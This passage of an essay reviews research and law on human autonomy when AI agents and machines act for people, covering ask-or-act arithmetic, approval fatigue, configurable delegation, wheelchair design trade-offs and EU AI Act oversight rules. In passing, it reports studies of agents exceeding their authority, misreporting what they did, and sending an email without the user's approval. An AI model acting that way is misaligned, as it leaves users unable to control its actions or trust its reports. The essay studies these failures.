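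Participants with a single option made more accurate decisions, which was almost inevitable. But they felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful than participants who had two or more options, and the gap grew as the experiment went on. A person who can only confirm one action has nothing to decide. Adding a second plausible option may increase a person's autonomy more than adding a sixth.

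The accuracy gain depends on a system that never makes a mistake. If the software had greyed out the right action, the participant would have had no way to save the drone. Among participants who had a real choice, those who felt more autonomous also decided more accurately. This doesn't show that feeling autonomous improves decisions, since understanding the task better may make people both feel more autonomous and decide more accurately.

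People can also keep exercising discretion after a design has taken it away from them. Faas and colleagues cite a study of loan officers whose main job had become entering data into an AI system and telling applicants the result. The bank's process left the officers no decisions to make, but some began to manipulate the data to influence the result, and nobody could see the decisions they made this way.

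### When to ask and when to act

A machine can vary how much it helps. In 1999, the computer scientist Eric Horvitz set out principles for interfaces in which either the person or the software can take the initiative. According to *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), he argued that an automated agent should compare the expected cost of acting with that of deferring to the user.

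Suppose an agent estimates a 90 per cent chance that its user wants a certain action. The action is worth 10 to her if she wants it, and a question costs her 2 in time and attention. The best choice depends on how much harm an unwanted action would do:

| | Unwanted action costs 60 | Unwanted action costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 |
| **Ask** | 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 | 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 |

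The agent should ask in the first case and act in the second, though it is equally confident in both. In general, asking is better when:

chance that the action is unwanted × harm it would do > cost of asking

With these numbers, the agent should ask whenever an unwanted action would cause a loss of more than 20. At 90 per cent confidence, it can rename a file without checking, since the user can easily change the name back, but it should ask before sending a letter of resignation. A more accurate agent needs to ask less often, but for the action that could cause a loss of 60, it should still ask unless its confidence is at least about 97 per cent.

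The calculation protects volition by giving the user the decisions in which a wrong guess would matter most to her. But whoever chooses the numbers has a lot of power. The maker of a shopping agent that earns a commission has an incentive to rate the harm of unwanted purchases as low, and the agent would then buy things when it ought to ask. The user would see only that it asked few questions. She needs to be able to see and change what the agent treats as harmful.

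The table also assumes that she reads each question and answers it correctly. *Approval fatigue* is the tendency of people who receive too many requests to approve them without much thought. If she approves a share *m* of the actions she would have refused on reflection, then in the case where a mistake costs 60:

value of asking = 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × m × 60 − 2 = 7 − 6m

If she lets half of the unwanted actions through, asking is worth 4, which is still better than acting. If she lets more than two-thirds through, asking is worth less than 3, and she would be better off if the agent acted without asking, because its questions interrupt her and give her little protection. An agent that asks about trivial matters can therefore make its important questions useless.

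Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, compared three versions of an AI agent that differed in whether and when they asked the user before sending a message. They recruited 450 adults in the United States, who gave the researchers real information about themselves, including things they did not want others to know. The agent then spoke for each participant in a simulated group chat with colleagues or relatives. One version needed approval for every message. Another sent everything by itself, while the participant could only watch. The third, selective version sent most messages by itself but asked the participant when a separate AI model detected something that might be sensitive.

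People with the selective agent felt more in control than people whose agent always asked (estimated difference 0.48, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.09 to 0.84). They also trusted the agent more and worried less about privacy. Zhang and colleagues used the same warning about sensitive content in every version, so the warning alone cannot explain the difference.

Their explanation is that constant requests tire people and shift responsibility onto them. This is plausible, but the study did not measure fatigue and took participants only about 15 minutes. People may instead have felt in control because the agent stopped when they would have wanted it to. Researchers could test for fatigue by following users for several weeks and recording how long they spend on each request and whether they start to approve messages they would once have refused.

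Users of the selective agent felt more in control without having more control, since they saw fewer messages before the agent sent them. Of these users, 68 per cent recognised that the agent had revealed private information, compared with 62 per cent of those who approved everything and 58 per cent of those who could only watch. With about 150 people using each version, the six-point gap between the first two groups could easily be due to chance.

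Across all versions, the detector also missed 61 of roughly 377 messages that contained sensitive information, or about one in six. The selective agent would have sent such messages without asking. The main results held when Zhang and colleagues excluded everyone affected by an error, but outside an experiment these errors would still affect users. The detector also knew nothing about the particular user, so it might flag a medical diagnosis that she tells everyone about and miss the name of a town she doesn't want her family to know she visited. Asking selectively preserves a user's volition only to the extent that the agent classifies as sensitive what she considers sensitive.

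### Regret after a job done well

A user can object to an action even when the agent has guessed correctly what she wanted. Pochampally and colleagues studied 20 computer science students who knew chatbots well but had little experience of agents that act for them. Each student completed five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages from its user's computer. After each task they gave ratings from 1 to 5:

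| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Find the final version of an assignment and check for missing material | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

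All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without checking with them, though most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this *delegation regret*, when a user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without her authorisation. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written and still thought it should have waited, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context".

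That student's complaint makes sense if volition applies to particular actions as well as to goals. The student had endorsed the plan to email the professor before the email existed, but could not have endorsed that particular email without reading it. The same thing happened on a smaller scale with the schedule, when eight students were surprised that the agent had also saved a file to their folder.

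Pochampally and colleagues think people withdraw their trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, rather than just because the stakes are high. They note that checking the assignment had higher stakes than the email but did not produce the same reaction. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect because the two tasks differed in several ways. The agent never submitted the assignment, so the students could check its answer before doing anything. The email also received the lowest rating for success, which may explain some of the lost trust. The students were also asked what had been most confusing or risky, which encouraged them to name a problem.

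Even so, the difference in how much they wanted the agent to ask is too large to dismiss, and it suggests that the ask-or-act calculation leaves out a loss to the user. Suppose she loses 2 whenever the agent acts without authorisation, even if she wanted the result. For the action whose failure would lose her only 5, acting is then worth 6.5 instead of 8.5. Asking is worth 7, so the agent should now ask. The loss from acting without authorisation will be close to zero for a file search and substantial for a message sent in her name.

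Fifteen of the 20 students wanted better previews of what the agent was about to do. A preview gives the user something definite to endorse, and it matters most just before an action becomes final. An agent could draft an email, look up the address and attach the right document without asking, then show the user the result before sending it. This interrupts the user once instead of four times, which also makes approval fatigue less likely.

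Previews work only for actions the agent announces. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities for failures of delegation. They found 4,367 posts in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user did not expect, and sorted the failures into 23 kinds. The failures included agents exceeding their authority, misreporting what they had done, and using up time and money without making progress.

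Mittal and colleagues then showed descriptions of these failures to 73 experienced users of agents. The kinds of failure that participants considered most severe were also those they considered hardest to notice. This makes it risky to rely on users to catch failures, and the automation conundrum adds to the risk, since people watch reliable systems less closely.

People who had experienced a failure thought it easier to notice than people who had not. Experience may have taught them what to look for, but people who missed a failure would also have counted themselves as not having experienced it. The posts have the same limitation, because people don't complain online about failures they never noticed. For volition, this means a user needs a record of the agent's actions that does not depend on the agent's own summary. If an agent reports that it cancelled a subscription, the user should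 be able to see the company's confirmation.

### Setting the terms in advance

The students would have been happier with an agent that searched files freely and always stopped before sending an email. Configurable delegation lets users give such instructions themselves by separating three things that a single slider from "manual" to "automatic" runs together. *Execution* is carrying out the task. *Approval* is saying yes or no to an action before it happens. *Final authority* is the power to overrule a decision, undo it or change the rules. Suppose a man with failing eyesight uses a software agent to help with his paperwork:

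| Task | Who carries it out | Who approves it | Who has final authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting his post | The agent | Nobody | He does |
| Writing to an old friend | He dictates, and the agent types | He does, after hearing it read aloud | He does |
| Reordering a prescription | The agent | He does | His doctor |
| Moving his savings | The agent | His daughter, because he asked her to | He does, and he can end her role |

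He decides very little about his post and approves none of the transfers from his savings, but the arrangement is still his, because he set it up and can change it. His volition depends much more on the last column than the others. If the company behind the agent could change the rules overnight, he might lose control of the arrangement even while still approving every letter.

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, found evidence that people think about these matters separately. Their survey covered 45 possible uses of AI agents in nine areas of life. Each of the 289 participants, all US adults who had used AI before, considered one use from each area, which produced 2,601 answers. They rated how much of the task they would want an AI system to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all), if it could do the whole task.

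Travel had the highest average, at 2.40, and mental health and emotional support the lowest, at 1.51. Across all areas, only 16 per cent of answers were for no automation and 15 per cent for the AI doing everything. People wanted more automation if they trusted the AI more, had already used it for that task or expected to save money. They wanted less if they worried that their lives would become less exciting or fulfilling.

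Wheeler and colleagues found in a survey that how much collaboration people thought a task needed did not predict how much of it they wanted the AI to do, after controlling for other factors. With a slider, people can be more involved only by having the machine do less, but in this survey those were separate preferences. About a quarter of the written responses asked the AI both to carry out the task and to work alongside the person.

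In the survey, 25 per cent of answers about communication favoured having the AI do the entire task, a larger share than in any other area. Yet the students studied by Pochampally and colleagues most wanted the agent to ask first when the task was emailing a professor. The two findings are compatible if people want an agent to do all the work of an email but want to decide for themselves whether to send it.

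Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often prefer "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a human keeps authority over important decisions. Some participants described this arrangement, including one who wanted an agent to find an appointment but ask before confirming it. But only 8.8 per cent of the written responses explicitly asked for the power to review, approve or overrule. Participants who did not ask for it may have taken it for granted or not thought about it.

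The students' reactions suggest that some people realize they want to approve an agent's actions only after it has acted without asking. The survey participants were judging imaginary agents that had never sent anything in their name. If that explains the difference, new users who are asked to choose permissions on the first day will later regret many of their choices. It would be safer to start by requiring approval for actions that others can see or that nobody can undo, and to let users relax the rules as they gain experience.

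Setting the terms may also protect the sense of agency when a machine acts alone. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people to imagine using four versions of a household robot and to rate their sense of agency with each from 1 to 5. They then estimated separately how much it mattered that the robot acted by itself and that a third party, either its maker or a hired operator, controlled what it did. Their estimates imply the following differences from a robot that the user steers:

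| Robot | Change in sense of agency |
|---|---|
| Acts by itself, as the user has taught it | −0.87 |
| Acts by itself, as its maker programmed it | −1.88 |
| Moves under the remote control of a hired operator | −2.00 |

The operator's robot had no machine autonomy, since a person controlled every movement, but participants expected to feel no more agency with it than with the fully automatic one. People seem to lose much less agency when a robot acts alone if they have taught it what to do. This fits the claim that machine autonomy and human autonomy do not add up to a fixed total.

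However, the descriptions of the robots differed in other ways. Participants read that they could use a controller to take over the robot they had taught, and that the fully automatic robot might start some tasks without a command. They may have valued being able to take over more than being able to teach. The sample was also small and young, 18 of the 21 participants were women, and nobody used a robot. Teaching a robot and taking it over both let people keep final authority, so the result gives some support to configurable delegation, but designers need to know which matters more.

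Participants also put more weight on their own control when the risk was higher, such as when the robot was preparing a snack for a child with allergies rather than doing simple chores. Some would accept a hired operator for certain tasks, depending on how much they trusted the operator. For example, a parent might let an operator water the plants while she is away but still want to choose her child's food herself.

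Configuring all this takes effort. A user who set execution, approval and final authority for each of the 45 uses in Wheeler and colleagues' survey would make 135 decisions before the agent did anything. Pochampally and colleagues warn that people faced with too many permissions may allow everything or block everything. They suggest a few rules, similar to a phone's permission settings. For example, the agent could always ask before sending an email, never ask before searching files, and ask once about saving files and remember the answer.

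An agent could also infer the rules from what its user has approved in the past, which would save her most of the work. But if approval fatigue led her to accept requests without reading them, the agent would treat her inattention as permission to act more freely and ask her less often. She should therefore be able to see any inferred rule in plain words and cancel it.

Users may also need help working out which parts of a task they want to keep. In *On Autonomy and Meaning in Human-Automation Interaction*, Sadeghian and Hassenzahl (2023) criticise the common practice of giving machines whatever they can do reliably and leaving people with the rest. They would divide tasks according to people's psychological needs as well as performance. They cite a study in which drivers found adaptive cruise control supportive but found driving less meaningful with it, even though it automates only a small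 part of driving.

Sadeghian and Hassenzahl also suggest that people may feel less autonomous when they delegate a task than when they do it themselves. They do not test this, and it will not be true of everyone. They quote the computer scientist Pattie Maes, who said that she would not want to repair her car's engine even if it had a perfect interface. Driving and engine repair both take skill, and a designer could not tell from a description of either whether a particular person would find it meaningful or a nuisance. Jonathan Ko's designers learned by asking him that he wanted to choose the timing of each bite himself and to have the collision model "totally" automated.

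Settings chosen in advance cannot cover everything that happens during a task. With Tyler Schrenk, Nanavati and colleagues listed what can go wrong while a robot feeds someone. The user may start coughing, get drawn into a conversation, press the wrong button or decide that she no longer wants the bite on the fork. Someone who has approved a bite and then begins to cough must be able to withdraw her approval before the fork arrives. In some earlier systems the robot controlled the sequence of steps. Nanavati and colleagues had the user's web app control it instead, so Ko could interrupt the arm at any moment.

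## What limits on machine autonomy and user control follow

Even if Peters and colleagues are right that nobody can have too much autonomy, in the sense that no amount of volition does harm, it doesn't follow that designers should give users as much control as possible and machines as little autonomy as possible. That would go much further than letting Jonathan Ko interrupt his feeding robot.

Even if people cannot have too much autonomy, it would follow that designers should maximize user control and minimize machine autonomy only if control always increased volition, machine autonomy always reduced it, and nothing else mattered enough to outweigh it. Ko's wish to have the collision model automated counts against the first assumption, and the robot that made Sally's tea counts against the second. The third is mistaken because more of something can be harmless in itself but not worth what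 people must give up to get it. No car can be too safe for its passengers, but a car that never went faster than walking pace would be very safe and hardly worth owning.

### Three wheelchairs

Suppose a team is designing a powered wheelchair for busy buildings. In design A, the rider steers and the chair never interferes. In design B, she steers, but the chair slows down and swerves to avoid obstacles. In design C, she names a room and the chair drives her there. The team measures how willingly riders act, on a scale from 0 to 10, and counts a trip as a failure if the chair hits something or someone. It then takes off half a point for each percentage point of failures:

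score = volition − 0.5 × failure rate in per cent

| Design | Volition | Failure rate | Score | Score if volition counts only up to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4% | 7.00 | 5.00 |
| B | 7 | 0.5% | 6.75 | 6.75 |
| C | 4 | 0.3% | 3.85 | 3.85 |

Design A has the highest score, but the team will choose B if it first rules out any chair that fails on more than 1 per cent of trips. Even without a failure limit, it will choose B if it thinks that volition above 7 adds nothing.

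The failure limit and the cap on volition pick the same chair for unrelated reasons. Someone who thinks that people can never have too much volition can still accept the failure limit, because it concerns collisions. The difference shows up if better steering cuts A's failure rate to 0.5 per cent, so that both A and B meet the limit. The choice then depends on what volition above 7 is worth:

| Each point of volition above 7 | Score for A | Score for B | Choice |
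|---|---|---|---|
| Helps as much as the points below 7 | 8.75 | 6.75 | A |
| Adds nothing | 6.75 | 6.75 | Either |
| Does as much harm as each earlier point did good | 4.75 | 6.75 | B |

Riders are oversatisfied only if the extra points do harm, so the dispute over oversatisfaction matters most when the designs are about equally safe. It can also matter when the improved A costs more to build, because a team that thinks the extra volition keeps helping may pay for A, while one that thinks it adds nothing will build B.

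With the original chairs, much more depends on how serious the team thinks a collision is. A beats B only if the team deducts less than 2 ÷ 3.5, or about 0.57, points of volition for each percentage point of failures. If it deducts 0.6, B wins by 6.7 to 6.6. Two teams could therefore agree completely about autonomy and still build different chairs. The same arithmetic is a reason not to leave everything to the machine, because C beats B only if the team deducts more than 15 points for each percentage point of failures, which is more than the whole volition scale.

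In *Design for Human Autonomy*, van de Poel, Abou Eddahab-Burke and colleagues (2025) distinguish four ways for designers to handle conflicts between values. Designers can optimise, as with the wheelchair score. They can *satisfice*, which means setting a minimum for each value and accepting a design that meets them all. More than one design may pass, as B and C would if the minimum for volition were 4. Designers can also *respecify* a value. If riders care mostly about when they leave and which way they go, the team might raise B's volition score by giving them more say over both while still preventing collisions with furniture. Finally, designers can innovate, as the team did when it removed the conflict by improving A's steering.

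### When to limit a user's control

How strict the failure limit should be depends on who gets hurt. If a collision only bruises the rider and she knows the risk, there is a good case for letting her choose A. But the people she might hit in a corridor have not agreed to that risk. In the weighted score, her volition can offset their injuries, which is a reason to set a firm limit on harm to other people and give her more say over risks to herself.

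Designers can also use safety as an excuse for ignoring what users want. In the Delft guidance, Simon Parkin gives the example of a web browser that warns someone away from a site that "might" be malicious. The browser's makers count this as a success, but the user wanted to buy concert tickets and the warning doesn't offer another way to get them. The wheelchair team would make the same mistake if it recorded only collisions. A chair that stopped at every obstacle would have few collisions but might never reach the room. Design B also restricts the rider's steering, but it still takes her where she wants to go.

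Other people's autonomy can justify limits on user control even when a machine works as intended. An app that turns an ordinary photograph of a woman into a realistic nude may do exactly what its user wants, and he may use it entirely by choice. Giving him more control would make the harm to her worse. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that make such images of identifiable people without their consent, and its stated reasons include the victims' personal autonomy.

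A user's attention and skills also limit how much control a system should give her, but this limit serves her own goals. Some people who cannot speak may be able to use brain signals to produce synthetic speech, and a language model can speed this up by predicting their words. Stephen Rainey points out in the Delft guidance that the prediction may differ from what the speaker meant, and how large a difference is acceptable remains an open question. A speaker who had to approve every word would have more control but might be too slow to join a conversation.

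The answer probably depends on what she is saying. An odd word in a chat about the weather does little harm, but she should be able to check each word before she consents to an operation. She should also be able to change any limit that exists for her convenience. She might want to approve more of her words as she gets faster, or fewer on a day when she is tired. Forcing her to make many trivial decisions would not bring her closer to what Raz called an adequate range of options.

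### Deciding what to delegate

The best-known proposal for limiting machine autonomy comes from Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*. They compared six sets of ethical principles for AI, which contained 47 principles in total, and found autonomy explicitly stated in four of the six. From these they drew a "decide-to-delegate" model:

1. People know how the machine would act in their place.
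2. They decide which decisions to make themselves and which to hand over.
3. They can take back any decision they have handed over.

Floridi and Cowls give the example of a pilot who can switch off the autopilot and fly the plane. They call this power "meta-autonomy", because it is a power to decide who decides. They accept that a good reason to delegate, such as better results, can outweigh the loss of control, so their proposal doesn't require designers to minimise machine autonomy.

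The model supports several limits on machine autonomy. Together with a ban on manipulation, they would have these consequences for the wheelchair that drives itself:

| Limit | What it requires of design C |
|---|---|
| Consent | The rider knows how the chair chooses routes before she relies on it |
| Refusal | She can turn it down and still get around |
| Override | She can stop or redirect it during a trip |
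| Reversibility | She can go back to steering for herself |
| No manipulation | It doesn't secretly take her past the gift shop because the shop pays |

"Reversible" can mean that a person can end the delegation or that she can undo what the machine has done. The students whose agent emailed their professor could have withdrawn its permission to send messages, but that would not have unsent the email. For actions that nobody can undo, designers need a safeguard that works beforehand, such as a request for approval or a ten-minute hold on a payment.

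A rule that people can always take back control immediately would sometimes defeat their purposes. Suppose a man who is trying to stop gambling tells his banking agent to block payments to casinos for six months, even if he later asks it to stop. The block would be useless if he could cancel it with one tap. Floridi and Cowls ask only that delegation remain overridable "in principle", which would allow the agent to wait a week or require a friend's agreement before lifting the block.

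But the same phrase would allow a company to make customers spend a month on the phone before they could cancel. The gambler's delay is different because he chose it and it serves his own values. A sensible rule would make delegation easy to end by default and let users choose to make it harder, as long as they could still end it in an emergency.

Some decisions should perhaps stay with people even if a user would hand them over. In one of the documents that Floridi and Cowls compared, a House of Lords committee states that AI should never have "the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". A user's consent can't justify giving a machine the power to hurt somebody else.

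### Which people decide

Prunkl points out that Floridi and Cowls leave it unclear who the "humans" in their model are. They could be users, operators, citizens or everyone, and each answer would lead to very different machines and institutions. The autopilot shows how different:

| Who must be able to take control back | What this would require |
|---|---|
| The pilot | A switch in the cockpit, and enough practice to fly without the autopilot |
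| The passengers | Information before they book, and another way to travel |
| Citizens | A regulator that can ground the aircraft |

If every seat on a plane had a switch to override the autopilot, passengers would have much more control, but flying would be terrifying. Passengers can consent to the flight or refuse to board, but no single passenger should be able to override the autopilot in the air. The model therefore works best if different people hold different powers, though someone then has to decide who gets which powers.

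Limits on machine autonomy and user control are harder to set when the people affected want different things. Aid organisations use drones to survey damage after a disaster and to deliver supplies such as vaccines and blood. In the Delft guidance, Tina Comes recommends that aid workers keep final authority over decisions that involve moral trade-offs or a community's preferences. She also wants communities to have a say in when, how and where the drones fly. These recommendations can conflict. If two villages need blood and there is only one drone, each may want it first, or both may agree that the more remote village should take priority while the aid workers favour the larger one.

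One way to divide authority is by whom each decision affects. A village could decide whether drones that deliver blood may film its streets between trips, since that mostly affects its residents. If two villages need the same blood, neither can fairly decide which of them gets it, so that decision should go to someone who answers to both. Even a right to stop the drone should be designed carefully, because anyone who grounds it to protect her privacy may delay someone else's transfusion.

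People who urgently need help can hardly say no. Comes warns that their need can lead to experiments on them. She therefore recommends settling in advance when organisations may use drones, what happens to the information, and how the software decides who gets help first. People can argue about these rules much more freely before a flood starts.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act gives legal force to some of these limits. The European Commission's *Article 14* contains its rules on human oversight. They cover only "high-risk" systems, a category that includes certain uses in areas such as hiring and lending, and AI that affects the safety of certain products. Providers, the companies that develop such systems or put them on the market, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee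 a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on its output too readily
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state

Stricter rules apply to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

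Article 14 requires oversight to match a system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, but it doesn't set a maximum level of autonomy. A more autonomous machine may therefore need better monitoring or a more reliable way to stop it. This fits the wheelchair example, in which C's autonomy was no reason to ban it but increased the rider's need for an override.

Article 14 also partly answers Prunkl's question. It gives the power to override a system to the people assigned to oversee it, who often work for the organisation using the system. If a bank's software refuses a loan, the article is meant to let a bank employee reverse the refusal, but it gives the applicant no such power. It is meant to protect her health, safety and fundamental rights, not to let her decide what to delegate.

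The Act's ban on manipulation (*Article 5*) covers far more than high-risk systems. It applies to AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The techniques must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the underlying goal is to protect people's ability to make autonomous decisions.

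The requirement of significant harm makes the legal limit much narrower than the ethical one. The ban probably doesn't apply to the automated car that secretly exploits its passenger's tiredness and loneliness to bring a restaurant customers, if she loses only half an hour and the price of a mediocre meal. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, calls for case-by-case assessment, so a car that used the same trick to steer a gambling addict into a casino could well be illegal.

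The European Union changed several of the Act's dates in July 2026:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on making realistic intimate images without consent | 2 December 2026 |
| Oversight duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The duties for the listed uses would otherwise have begun in August 2026. The amendment attributes the delay to late technical standards and to countries being slow to set up the responsible authorities. It also exempts many existing products. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the duties begin, it can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

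The amendment took machinery out of most of the AI Act and requires the Commission to add matching protections to the EU's machinery rules, which must apply by 2 August 2028. A company that makes factory robots will therefore find its oversight duties mainly in the machinery rules.

The Delft guidance is voluntary, but it covers much that the Act's oversight rules leave out. Alfrink lists seven principles for AI. Some resemble the Act's requirements, such as human override, openness about how a system works, and interfaces that don't manipulate people. He also wants designers to support the autonomy of groups and to let everyone involved negotiate what they expect from the system. A bank that followed this advice would ask borrowers, as well as its employees, which loan decisions the software should make.

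The guidance also separates autonomy into agency (the ability to make intentional decisions), freedom (choosing without interference) and responsibility (being able to give reasons for one's choices). Van de Poel and colleagues suggest that protecting autonomy may sometimes mean offering people fewer choices while leaving them able to give good reasons for accepting the system. In Design B, for example, the rider can't drive into a wall, but she can explain why she is happy with that.

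An employer can abuse this standard by giving workers reasons to accept a system that works against them. Víctor Muñoz Sanz describes automated greenhouses where wearable devices record workers' performance and rankings encourage them to compete. Workers may join in willingly and say they enjoy the competition. Whether their reasons are good depends on whether they would still accept the rankings if they knew how much the rankings had increased their workload.

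### Overseers without time or skill

The strongest practical objection to override rights is that many people cannot use them. A driver who has lost track of the road may be unable to prevent a crash even with a brake pedal. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem among experts in psychology and computer science who were asked to check an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating, although they knew the subject and had full authority to correct the grades.

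Faas and colleagues use four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. An overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her own behaviour, which she lacks if she is exhausted or drunk, and the motivation to do the job properly. A stop button meets only the first condition, so an organisation could install one, put a tired employee in charge of it and blame her for whatever the machine did.

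The law doesn't fully prevent this. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers means it doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias. Knowing about the bias also doesn't give an overseer more time. The 2026 amendment weakened a related duty, so that organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

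The best reply is that these are reasons to demand more than an override, not to do without one. Someone with time and skill but no power to intervene can only watch. The Act already requires some of this. *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (Springlex, 2024) requires organisations that use high-risk AI to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If "support" includes enough time, an employer who allowed 15 seconds for a difficult decision would break the rule, though this duty too has been postponed.

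Better design can also help an overseer find more errors in the same time. Suppose 8 of the 82 grades are wrong and checking one properly takes a minute. If she checks 20 answers at random in her 20 minutes, she can expect to find about two of the errors. If the software points her to 20 borderline answers that contain six of the errors, she can find all six. Workshop participants preferred strategies like this, such as concentrating on borderline cases or learning where the AI was weak. But an overseer who checks only borderline answers would miss the other two errors, so she should also check a few answers that the software rates as easy.

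Organisations can test whether an override works by planting errors and counting how many the overseers catch. If they miss most of the errors even with training and enough time, their approval should not count as a safeguard. The organisation would then have to restrict what the machine may do, make it stop safely by itself, or use a design that doesn't need anyone to step in.

Such tests might also show that skill varies too much for a single rule. The wheelchair team found that riders of A had a collision on 4 per cent of trips, but that average could come from a skilled half who had collisions on 0.5 per cent of trips and an unskilled half who had them on 7.5 per cent. If the team looked only at the average, it would then deny A to people who could use it safely. The 1 per cent limit would instead be a reason to offer A to riders who pass a test, much as people need a licence to drive,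 and to offer training to the others. A rider whose condition slows her reactions might never pass, but she could still use B.
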